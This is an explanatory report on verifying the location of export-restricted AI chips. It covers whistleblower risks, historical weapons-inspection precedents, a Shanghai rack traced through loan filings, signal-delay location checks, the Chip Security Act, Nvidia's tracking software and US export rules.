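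The Act is not yet law, as far as the public record shows. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Kean's version by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us. The Senate passed its version, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026), by unanimous consent on 20 May. The site lists the Senate bill's latest step as "held at the desk", meaning the House received it but did not send it to a committee.

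In November, members of both parties pressed for chip controls in the annual defense bill. The three measures already in the Senate's version did not include this measure, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed by then lapse.

A separate proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former staff and contractors of AI companies who report security lapses or violations. It probably wouldn't protect a freight forwarder's warehouse worker. The proposal was also still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

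### What the insider risks at home

American whistleblower protections are of limited use to people who work abroad. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled against Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer at Siemens in China who said the company had fired him for reporting corruption. It held that the securities whistleblower law's protection against retaliation did not apply outside the United States. Congress could write the chip law to cover retaliation abroad, but an American court would still struggle to get a technician in Shenzhen his job back.

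An insider in China could go to prison as well as lose their job. China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers giving foreign organizations documents, data or objects that relate to national security and interests. Under the criminal code, supplying state secrets or intelligence to foreigners normally carries five to ten years in prison. Especially serious cases carry ten years to life, and courts can impose the death penalty if the harm to the state is particularly grave. The location of a large stock of restricted chips could easily count as a state secret or intelligence, especially if the army uses them. Having the chips generally isn't a crime in China, so the insider can't claim to be reporting one. Colleagues also have a reason to watch for informants, because the Ministry of State Security has offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) or more since 2022 for the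 most valuable tips about spying.

Insiders face less risk in a country that helps enforce the controls. A Malaysian technician can report a suspected breach of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, and the country's whistleblower law protects people who go to its enforcement agencies, but not those who go straight to BIS. The United States could therefore learn more from Malaysian insiders by asking Malaysia to share its tips than by advertising rewards there.

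For insiders who take the risk anyway, Scher and Thiergart want guaranteed asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. Asylum helps only if the person can leave, and after a sudden departure the owner will know to move the servers.

### Natanz and the Iraqi documents

Two well-known disclosures in the history of weapons inspections show how much information from insiders can help inspectors. In one, on 14 August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group credited sources inside the country, though others have long suspected that a foreign intelligence service supplied the information. It described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. That December, American analysts used satellite pictures to identify Natanz as a probable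 uranium enrichment site.

The International Atomic Energy Agency asked Iran about the sites in September. Iran agreed to a visit in October but put it off. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, did not reach Natanz until 21 February 2003, more than six months after the disclosure. He found a pilot plant where workers had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuges. Later that year, inspectors detected particles of highly enriched uranium there.

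The tip correctly identified the site but gave an incomplete account of its purpose, which the visit then established. However, Natanz was a vast construction project that Iran couldn't move. Six months would be ample time to empty a data center. Servers also leave no trace comparable to uranium particles. An inspector who arrives late may find heavy power cables and empty racks, but nothing that identifies the chips.

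The defector in the Iraqi case, Hussein Kamel, knew far more. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons programs. He fled to Jordan on the night of 7 August 1995. The Iraqi government feared what he would reveal and changed its account of the programs within days. On 20 August it directed UN inspectors, who already had unusually broad powers in Iraq, to Kamel's chicken farm. They found about 150 boxes and trunks containing more than half a million pages on the weapons programs. The government claimed that Kamel had hidden them without its knowledge.

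Iraq then admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons and had begun a crash program in 1990 to build a nuclear bomb. Inspectors had already got Iraq to admit part of the biological program that July, using suppliers' records of the material Iraq had bought for growing bacteria. The boxes held little about that program, and the inspectors concluded that Iraq was still withholding documents.

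Kamel therefore helped mainly by making his government afraid that he had carried evidence out. The owner of a hidden data center might respond to a defection with a partial confession, but only if inspectors were already in the country and could check it. Kamel also told the UN that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons on his orders. This was largely true, but Iraq had destroyed many of them in secret, so the inspectors could not rely on his word. He returned home in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

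### False reports

Insiders can lie, and a reward or the promise of asylum gives them a reason to. Around 2000, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had applied for asylum in Germany, told German officials that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The US government repeated his account to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. Three days later, UN inspectors visited the site he had described and found a wall where he had said trucks drove in. He admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

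Physical inspection exposed the problem quickly, but the United States invaded Iraq the following month. Sources with a good record can also be wrong. In 2015 the group that had revealed Natanz claimed to have found another secret enrichment site, in Tehran, and published a photograph of what it said was a shielded door there. Researchers found the same picture on the website of an Iranian company that sells safes.

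The proposed American reward offers some protection against false reports, because BIS would pay only after collecting a fine, so someone who invented a data center would earn nothing. A false report would still waste investigators' time, and it could harm a company if a rival sent it. Deliberate false leads could do more damage under the draft international agreement, because each country would have to accept at most 20 challenge inspections a year. A state with something to hide could get its rival to use up those inspections on empty warehouses.

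### Sites with few staff

Wasil and colleagues expect owners to respond to whistleblower programs by keeping their organizations small and cutting staff off from inspectors. They suggest regular face-to-face interviews to get around such barriers, but inspectors can interview only people they know about.

The effect of staff numbers depends on how likely each person is to talk. If n people know about a site and each independently has a probability p of reporting it in any year, the chance of at least one report in five years is 1 − (1 − p)^(5n).

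| People who know | Chance of a report in five years if p = 0.1% | If p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 30 | 14% | 78% |
| 300 | 78% | More than 99.9% |

Nobody knows the value of p for chip smuggling. In 2016, the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated a leak rate of about four in a million per person per year, using past conspiracies that had come to light and assumptions that favored the conspirators. At that rate, even 300 people would have only a 0.6 percent chance of producing a leak in five years. Rewards and protection are meant to raise p, but they would have to raise it a great deal for the number of people in on the secret to help inspectors much.

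An owner could also spread its chips out. Suppose it has 10,000 accelerators and could keep them in one building, where 30 people know about them, or divide them among 100 sites with three people each. At p = 0.1 percent, the single building has a 14 percent chance of exposure in five years, which would reveal all the chips. With 100 sites, the chance of at least one report rises to 78 percent, but on average only one or two sites, with 100 to 200 accelerators, would be exposed. Dispersal makes it harder to use the chips together to train a large model, but an owner that mainly wanted to run finished models could accept that.

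## The case that documents and remote checks can replace the physical chip

An owner who spreads its accelerators over a hundred small sites still has to pay for them. It may borrow the money, ship the machines across a border or ask for a repair, and each step can leave a record with a serial number on it. An investigator who obtains such a record may not need to reach the machine, because a trace requires a number that identifies the item and a sales record to look it up in. A serial number from a bank's list of collateral can be looked up in the same way as one read off the hardware.

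Weapons investigators already trace some items from photographs alone, and owners of diverted servers may leave better evidence. Having the chips is generally legal in China, so owners there have little reason to hide them from their banks. Documents also avoid the problem of permission, because a reporter may be able to read an owner's loan papers from another country.

### The rack in Shanghai

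On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Shipping these chips to China has always required a US licence. According to the report as carried by The Straits Times, *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, the equipment included a GB300 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 accelerators that can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Alice Huang founded Megaspeed, the Singapore company under US investigation.

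The trace took four steps:

1. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao offered the hardware as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank. The bank's filings gave the rack's serial number.
2. Bloomberg's reporters entered the number in a public warranty database. It returned the name of the maker, Gigabyte, and a model name that matched Gigabyte's version of the GB300 NVL72.
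3. The reporters asked Gigabyte who had bought the rack. Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy.
4. On 30 November, as its shares fell, Gigabyte held a press conference and said it had matched the number to a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025.

Gigabyte described the rack as a sample unit. The Rakyat Post reported that the company said it had obtained the necessary export permits and that the customer had signed an agreement not to divert the equipment. Gigabyte did not name the customer, but NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026) reports that it said the customer was not among the companies Washington had blacklisted the week before. Gigabyte said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai, and that neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it.

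The same kind of paperwork revealed more hardware. A second firm, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server, also based on Blackwell chips, when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. It also listed 32 servers with H200 chips at the site. A third, Shanghai Longjie, pledged servers with chips from the older Hopper generation for a loan of 200 million yuan. According to The Straits Times, Reuters separately found Chinese central bank records of up to $270 million in AI equipment that companies linked to Huang had used to raise money. The records listed much of the equipment at the same data center.

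Trade data show a possible route. In May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. The customs document listed the goods as "storage chassis" but used the tariff code for computing servers. The unit price of $264,108 was far too high for a storage chassis but about right for a server with Hopper chips. At that price the shipment held about 42 units, while the loan papers list 32 H200 servers, and nobody has shown that they are the same machines.

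No published account reports that anyone from outside the site has seen or handled the GB300 rack. Bloomberg worked from filings and Gigabyte from its own sales records. Bloomberg found a serial number in a loan document, although several outlets wrote that the rack itself had been "found" or "discovered" in the data center. Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted hardware to the site, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

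### Procurement and trade records

The Shanghai case began with an unusually helpful document, but researchers have also looked for diverted chips systematically. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, published an analysis of Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The purchases were small parts of multimillion-dollar contracts with little-known suppliers.

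C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments averaged $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-accelerator server, but their sizes varied widely. One Hong Kong importer traded $8.7 million worth in a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

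These records give names, dates and prices, which customs officers could use to choose shipments to open. They are weaker evidence that particular chips arrived. C4ADS wrote that the chips "likely" reached Chinese users. A procurement record shows what a university agreed to buy, but the supplier might deliver something else. Some of the high-value trade records had no figures for weight, freight or insurance, or gave suspiciously round values. Vietnam also has chip-testing plants, so a shipment there can have an innocent purpose.

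C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so it would have missed any that smugglers declared as "storage chassis". It said its findings almost certainly understate the traffic. The two totals come to about $15 million, while prosecutors say the buyer in the Supermicro case alone took $2.5 billion worth of servers.

### How signal delay limits a chip's location

Electronic checks could cover chips that never appear in a revealing document. The most promising type measures how long a chip takes to answer a landmark server, a trusted computer that a government or chipmaker sets up in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number to sign with its built-in key, as inspectors would during a visit.

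The reply time limits how far away the chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so for a total delay of t milliseconds:

maximum distance = 300 × t ÷ 2 = 150 × t kilometres

Suppose an operator says a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, about 30 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. If the landmark receives a reply 3 milliseconds after sending a query, the chip must be within 450 kilometres of it. The chip can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds, and at least 38 through optical fibre, where light travels about a third slower. Any reply within 13 milliseconds would rule out the whole Chinese mainland, since even the island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

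To defeat this check while the chip stays in Shanghai, the operator would have to extract the chip's key and use it on a computer near the landmark. A relay in Johor wouldn't be enough, because it would still have to wait for the chip's signature to arrive from Shanghai.

Slow answers are much less informative. A 70-millisecond answer sets a limit of 10,500 kilometres, which includes both Shanghai and Johor, so the chip may be in China or the network may be congested. The landmark also has to be close when the permitted location is near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a 3-millisecond answer to a landmark there would leave much of southern China possible. Ruling out China would require an answer within about 0.9 milliseconds, including the time the chip spends signing.

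*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimated that a software-only version of the method would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that such signals were the cheapest way to meet the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

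### The Chip Security Act

That bill, the Chip Security Act, would make exporters fit advanced AI chips with a way to detect diversion. Members of Congress introduced it in the House in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. Only the committee voted that day, although Kozlowskyj (2026) wrote in *AI Chip Smuggling* that Congress had approved the bill. Sponsors then sought to attach it to the annual defense bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to clear it for the final version, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

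People often describe the Act as a tracking law, but it may not require remote tracking. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would accept any of several mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certifications from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips;
- location checks through a landmark server;
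- other methods that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the March 2026 version of the bill still allowed on-site audits and gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. Eastland described the version in the defense bill as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. Commerce could therefore rely on people walking through data centers and counting servers. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, reasonably objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits without saying they must be random or unannounced, so operators could prepare for them.

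Industry groups have objected mainly to the remote option. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says working prototypes already exist on Nvidia's H100.

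Even if the checks work on a few chips, a determined owner might be able to defeat them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the tracking software could give hackers a way in, and that owners can easily fake a location when the chip just reports its own. Delay checks are harder to fake, as explained above. Supporters concede that software is less secure than tamper-proof hardware, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that software checks would still deter large data center projects, whose owners would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips.

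An industry council also raised a commercial objection, arguing in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that foreign buyers already worry about the privacy of American technology and would worry more if Washington could demand reports on what their chips were doing. This objection applies mainly to the "workload verification" mentioned in one version of the bill, since a delay check shows where a chip could be but not what it is doing.

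Even a successful law would do little about chips already in China. The March text applied to chips when someone exports, re-exports or transfers them, and the owners of smuggled chips won't install an update that reveals them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) includes one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

### Nvidia's location software

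Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate about smuggling. The software, which Nvidia first presented in 2025, would let customers show US officials during an audit where their chips are.

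An open-source program on each server collects data about the accelerators and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program can also confirm cryptographically that Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips are genuine. It works with older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but without that check. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the program uses signal delay to assess location. Nvidia hasn't explained exactly how it will verify locations in an audit or when the tracking requirement takes effect.

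The software covers more than 100,000 accelerators, fewer than the 136,000 that customs records show Megaspeed alone importing. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia has announced no penalties for customers who don't comply. The customer also controls the server and can stop the program or disconnect the machine. Nvidia seems to recognize these limits, because it said in the same announcement that it would also send people to check chips at customers' sites after delivery.

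### Machines that exist only on paper

A borrower has a reason to exaggerate its collateral, and it can pledge a machine it doesn't have. In 2014 banks discovered that a company at the Chinese port of Qingdao had pledged the same stocks of metal to several lenders. A borrower could list a server twice just as easily.

Gigabyte's records show that the serial number in the Shanghai filing belongs to a real rack, which rules out the simplest fraud, an invented number. Someone at Shanghai Shuoyao either had the rack or got the number from someone who had seen it or its paperwork. The rack could still be in Malaysia, or it could have been in Shanghai when the bank made the loan and have left since.

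The size of the loan is another reason for caution. At the 2025 Chinese price for B200 chips, 72 accelerators would cost about 27 million yuan, less than a third of the 96 million that Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed. The GB300 is newer and probably costs more, but the loan very likely had other security too, so the bank may have had less reason to inspect this rack.

Documents about future purchases are even weaker evidence. In July 2025 Bloomberg reviewed investment approvals, tenders and company filings for dozens of planned data centers in western China, mostly in Xinjiang. The companies hoped to install about 115,000 H100 and H200 chips. US officials estimated at the time that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). That estimate may have been far too low, given the later estimate of more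 than 450,000. But the plans couldn't show how many chips had arrived, because a company can win approval for a data center and never get the chips.

Investigators can lose access to the documents as well. In 2023 Chinese providers of company and procurement records cut off many foreign users, and Beijing could restrict loan filings in the same way now that Bloomberg has shown how useful they are. A borrower can also leave out the serial numbers, as Shanghai Kezhan did for its 32 H200 servers. The model names began with a Gigabyte prefix, but Gigabyte can't trace a sale from the model name alone.

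### Chips that don't answer

A remote check works only on a chip that has power, a network connection and software that responds to the check. An owner in Shanghai can block the landmark's messages and keep using the chips on a private network. The check then shows only that the chips have stopped responding.

If the rules require every chip to answer a remote check each week, a diverted chip that stays silent will soon show up on a list of missing ones. Honest operators will also have silent chips, because some hardware fails. The Meta failure figures imply about 580 faulty accelerators a year in a cluster of 10,000. If each is offline for two weeks, about 22 will be silent on an average day (580 × 2 ÷ 52). Inspectors could ignore that many silent chips and risk missing a small diversion, or they could ask to see them.

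New chips stay offline for longer. Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that delay checks show little while chips are in shipping or storage. The servers in the Supermicro case allegedly went to China during this stage.

Avellar recommends remote checks as a first line of detection rather than a replacement for visits. When something looks wrong, the next step is to send inspectors or ask for a video tour. Video is cheaper than a visit, but an operator could stage it or use AI to fake it. Remote checks therefore reduce the number of sites that inspectors have to enter, but inspectors still need physical access when a chip fails to respond.

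### What handling the Shanghai rack would add

The documents already identify the first buyer of the GB300 rack, which weapons investigators usually struggle to do. Unlike an inspection of the hardware, they also show that Chinese lenders knew about restricted Nvidia equipment and accepted it as security, and that the finance company that lent to Shanghai Kezhan belongs to a Shanghai government agency.

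| Question | Answer from the documents | What handling the hardware would add |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the rack and who bought it? | Gigabyte, which shipped it to an unnamed Malaysian customer | Very little |
| Is it in Shanghai? | A borrower listed it there in 2026 | Proof for the day of the visit |
| Are all 72 accelerators in it? | Unknown, since the number identifies the rack | A count, and an identity for each working chip |
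| Has anyone used it? | Unknown | Fault records, and whether it is running |
| How did it reach China? | Unknown | Possibly shipping labels, but probably nothing |
| Who sold the 32 H200 servers? | Unknown | Serial numbers that Gigabyte could match to a sale |

An inspector would gain the most from the last row. If each H200 server holds eight accelerators, the 32 servers contain 256, more than three times as many as the rack. The paper trace has stopped at the model name, and an inspector could read the missing numbers in an afternoon.

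The rack's 72 accelerators may not stay together, because its computing trays slide out. An owner could spread them over several sites while the cabinet, with its original serial number, stays in Shanghai. Gigabyte probably knows which chips it installed, so an inspector could check the keys of the chips now in the rack against Gigabyte's list. If any were missing, that would be a reason to look for them at other sites.

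### When a paper trace is enough

How much proof officials need depends on what they want to do. To put a company on the Entity List, the US government needs reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company poses a significant risk to US security or foreign policy interests. A matched serial number and a buyer who can't explain it could well be enough. As far as the public record shows, Washington had not examined a diverted chip when it blacklisted Megaspeed in November.

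A company can stop selling to a customer without proof that the customer smuggled chips, and without knowing where the chips are. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that Nvidia had not found proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Nvidia had nevertheless put Megaspeed on its no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

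A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person knowingly broke the law. The rack wouldn't provide such proof either. Prosecutors would need messages, payments and shipping instructions, and they could get many of these in Malaysia without China's help.

Malaysian officials could make the paper trace convincing enough for a decision about the Malaysian customer by asking it to produce the rack. The rack weighs about 1.5 tonnes, so the customer can't plausibly have mislaid it. If the rack is there and its chips give the right signatures, the Shanghai filing was false. If the customer can't produce the rack and has no lawful explanation, the missing rack and the filing together should be enough to cut off the customer's supplies, even though nobody would have had physical access to the hardware. It would be harder to use this evidence to accuse China of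 breaking an international agreement, because Beijing could say that a private borrower had lied to its bank.

Inspectors could test whether paper traces are reliable in general by picking servers that documents place at particular sites in a cooperative country, then visiting without warning to see if they are there. If inspectors checked 59 at random and found every one, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of such records were wrong, because if 5 percent were wrong, the chance of finding all 59 would be just under 5 percent. No one appears to have published such a test.

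Outsiders can compare paper with hardware in only two cases, and the results differ. In Secaucus, the smugglers' own packing list matched what agents found in the boxes. In the Supermicro case, the genuine labels were allegedly on replicas. The packing list was for people who wanted to receive the right goods, while the labels were for inspectors. A loan filing is somewhere in between, because a lender wants real collateral but may not check it. Investigators who want to rely on the Shanghai filing should therefore find out whether anyone from Shanghai Innovation Bank went to see the rack.

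## Who can require a state or a company to admit inspectors

No foreign official can force the borrower in Shanghai to show its rack of Blackwell chips. American export rules apply to the chips wherever they are, but BIS officers have no power to enter a building in another country.

An inspector could get into a data center under the host state's own law, under a condition the buyer accepted to get the chips, under a treaty, or because the UN Security Council has ordered the state to cooperate. Any of these can work when everyone agrees, but they differ in what happens when the company or the state refuses.

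### The host state's own law

Police with a search warrant can enter a data center against the owner's wishes, open the servers and take them away. Customs officers often have similar powers over goods they suspect were illegally imported or exported. A willing host state is therefore a foreign investigator's best partner. It can let foreign experts join the search, or search the site itself and send them the serial numbers.

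But the police need to suspect a breach of local law. On 13 November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had re-exported any chips (The Business Times, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026). Re-exporting them without a permit would break Malaysian rules. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and a Chinese company used them over the internet, the operator may not have broken any Malaysian law.

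The New York Times alleged that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a data center in Johor belonging to the Malaysian company YTL. YTL Power called suggestions that its data centers had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" and said it supplied only space, power, cooling and connectivity. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can rent out data center space without knowing who logs in to the servers.

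Malaysia is drafting a law that would make operators disclose where their data centers are, who runs them, who their largest customers are, how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. The government expects to put the bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The trade ministry said in November that it did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. An analyst quoted in the article found this understandable, because most operators had promised their clients confidentiality and nobody had required them to report. So far ministers have described only a duty to declare chips, so officials would still need a power to enter data centers and check the declarations.

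Chinese law hinders foreign inspectors. The police have no crime to investigate, and the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. A data center manager in Shanghai who read out serial numbers to an American agent could be breaking the law.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The United States can't search a foreign data center, but it can decide whether the data center gets more chips. BIS tightened its terms in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

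Under the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government thinks the risk of diversion is elevated. National Law Review (2026) explains that buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports each month what it shipped, how much, and to whom. BIS decides other applications case by case, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. This gives the five governments a reason to help American inspectors but does not oblige them to.

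The rule also covers data centers anywhere in the world that serve Chinese companies. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data center that gives such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes. To calculate the figure for a chip, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is:

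12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s, or about 95 eight-accelerator servers

With the faster B200, an operator would reach the limit at about 330 chips. Dividing the chips among several sites doesn't avoid the limit if the sites work as one pool over a network, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Data centers that were already providing such access have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

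National Law Review and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) both describe the rule's requirements in detail, and neither mentions any power for US officials to enter a data center or examine a chip. The rule instead requires exporters to obtain and keep records of how the data center checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. Holland & Knight explain that if the data center won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use.

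An operator that wants more chips therefore has a strong reason to hand over its customer records. But the operator wrote those records, and nobody is required to open a server to check them. A company that can fake leases, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did, can also fake a customer list.

BIS could still require visits by making them a condition of individual licences. An operator that needs a licence by February might well agree. Outsiders may not find out, since US law generally keeps licence details confidential.

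The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on exporting some chips to China. Exporters must have an independent laboratory test these chips in the United States before shipping them. The tests confirm what the chips are while they can still be examined without Beijing's permission, but they don't show where the chips are after export.

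### The data-center program that the rule removed

The November rule also abolished a program that did provide for visits. BIS created it in October 2024 as an extension of its validated end-user program, under which it approves a trusted buyer in advance and exporters then don't need a separate licence for each shipment. The terms for data centers appear in Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024):

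- BIS would consider whether the operator agreed to on-site reviews by US officials, and could make such reviews a condition of approval.
- The host country's government was expected to give Washington assurances that the technology would be used safely and securely.
- Every six months the operator had to report its inventory of chips, when they had arrived, who had received them, what they were doing and who its customers were.
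- On request, the operator had to let BIS review these records on site.
- The operator could use the chips only at approved locations.

The regulation guaranteed only the review of records. Any broader right to inspect the hardware came from the operator's agreement and the conditions in its approval letter. If the operator refused an inspection, BIS could suspend or revoke the approval, which would stop further shipments under the program. BIS could not force entry or take back chips it had already allowed to ship.

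The program's main advantage was timing. BIS could get the operator to agree to visits and involve the host state before the chips shipped, when the buyer and its government both wanted something from Washington. The same request sounds like an accusation if it is made after a suspected diversion.

Even so, the program would have covered few sites. BIS expected only ten applications, and data centers in China and other countries under US arms embargoes could not apply. In January 2025 the Biden administration split the program in two, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries could seek "universal" approvals to build around the world, while others could seek "national" ones. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the wider rule that made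 this change, and it does not appear to have announced any approved data center before it abolished the program.

A seller can also write conditions into its contract, as Gigabyte did when it barred its Malaysian customer from diverting the rack. After the serial number turned up in Shanghai, Gigabyte asked the customer to explain and said it would stop supplying the customer if it confirmed a breach, The Rakyat Post reported. A contract could go further and let the seller inspect the rack at any time, and a court in the buyer's country might enforce that. But the contract binds only the customer that signed it, not whoever now has the rack in Shanghai.

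### Blacklisting Megaspeed

When a company won't cooperate, the US government can put it on the Entity List. BIS did this to Megaspeed and six related companies on 23 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send them goods subject to US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse it.

Commentators disagree about how much the Megaspeed listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, pointed out that BIS had left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. He argued that the listing would therefore have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia chips, which TSMC mostly makes in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware replied in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced accelerators wherever they are made. That seems right,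 because National Law Review and A&O Shearman both report that BIS kept the worldwide rule in November. Megaspeed may still be able to buy weaker chips and some networking equipment.

Malaysia did respond to the listing the next day, when its trade ministry said the investment authority would advise every data center operator in the country not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This went beyond Washington's formal restrictions, which covered the supply of goods, but it was only advice.

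This kind of pressure can work against inspectors. If Malaysian landlords evict Megaspeed, somebody will have to move its servers, possibly before anyone has recorded their serial numbers. Malaysia could avoid this by having officials count the servers before they are moved and record where they go, but it did not mention any such plan in its announcement.

A listing doesn't entitle BIS to see anything, either. If Megaspeed asked to be removed from the list, BIS could demand a full inspection first, but a company would have reason to accept that only if it hoped to buy American technology again.

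### China's terms for American visits

China has let American export officials inspect goods since the two governments reached an understanding on end-use visits in 2004. BIS sends each request to China's Ministry of Commerce, which arranges the visit and sends its own officials along, so a surprise inspection is impossible. If the ministry doesn't want a visit, it can delay its answer.

The same problem affected the original validated end-user program, which, unlike the data-center version, covered companies in China. Those companies had accepted on-site reviews, but the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in 2008 that the Commerce Department had approved the companies without first agreeing with Beijing on how to carry out the reviews.

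In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government prevented a check on a company for 60 days, BIS would put that company on its Unverified List, which makes exporting to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS would move the company to the Entity List. China then allowed more checks, and that December BIS took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List. This is probably the best evidence that trade pressure can get American inspectors into buildings in China.

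However, those companies had a reason to accept inspection, because it let them keep buying American goods lawfully. An owner of smuggled accelerators can't clear its name by showing them to inspectors. The arrangement is also meant for goods that the United States exported to a known Chinese user, while the paperwork for a smuggled server points to Malaysia or some other country. An owner would also have plenty of time to move the servers in the 120 days before BIS imposes its main penalty.

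### A treaty right that nobody has used

All of these approaches let the host state refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is meant to prevent this. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to turn the inspectors away.

The request for an inspection goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries it out. The organisation's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so. An inspection under Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement would be much easier to block, because the suspected state could stop it alone if it sat on the agreement's council.

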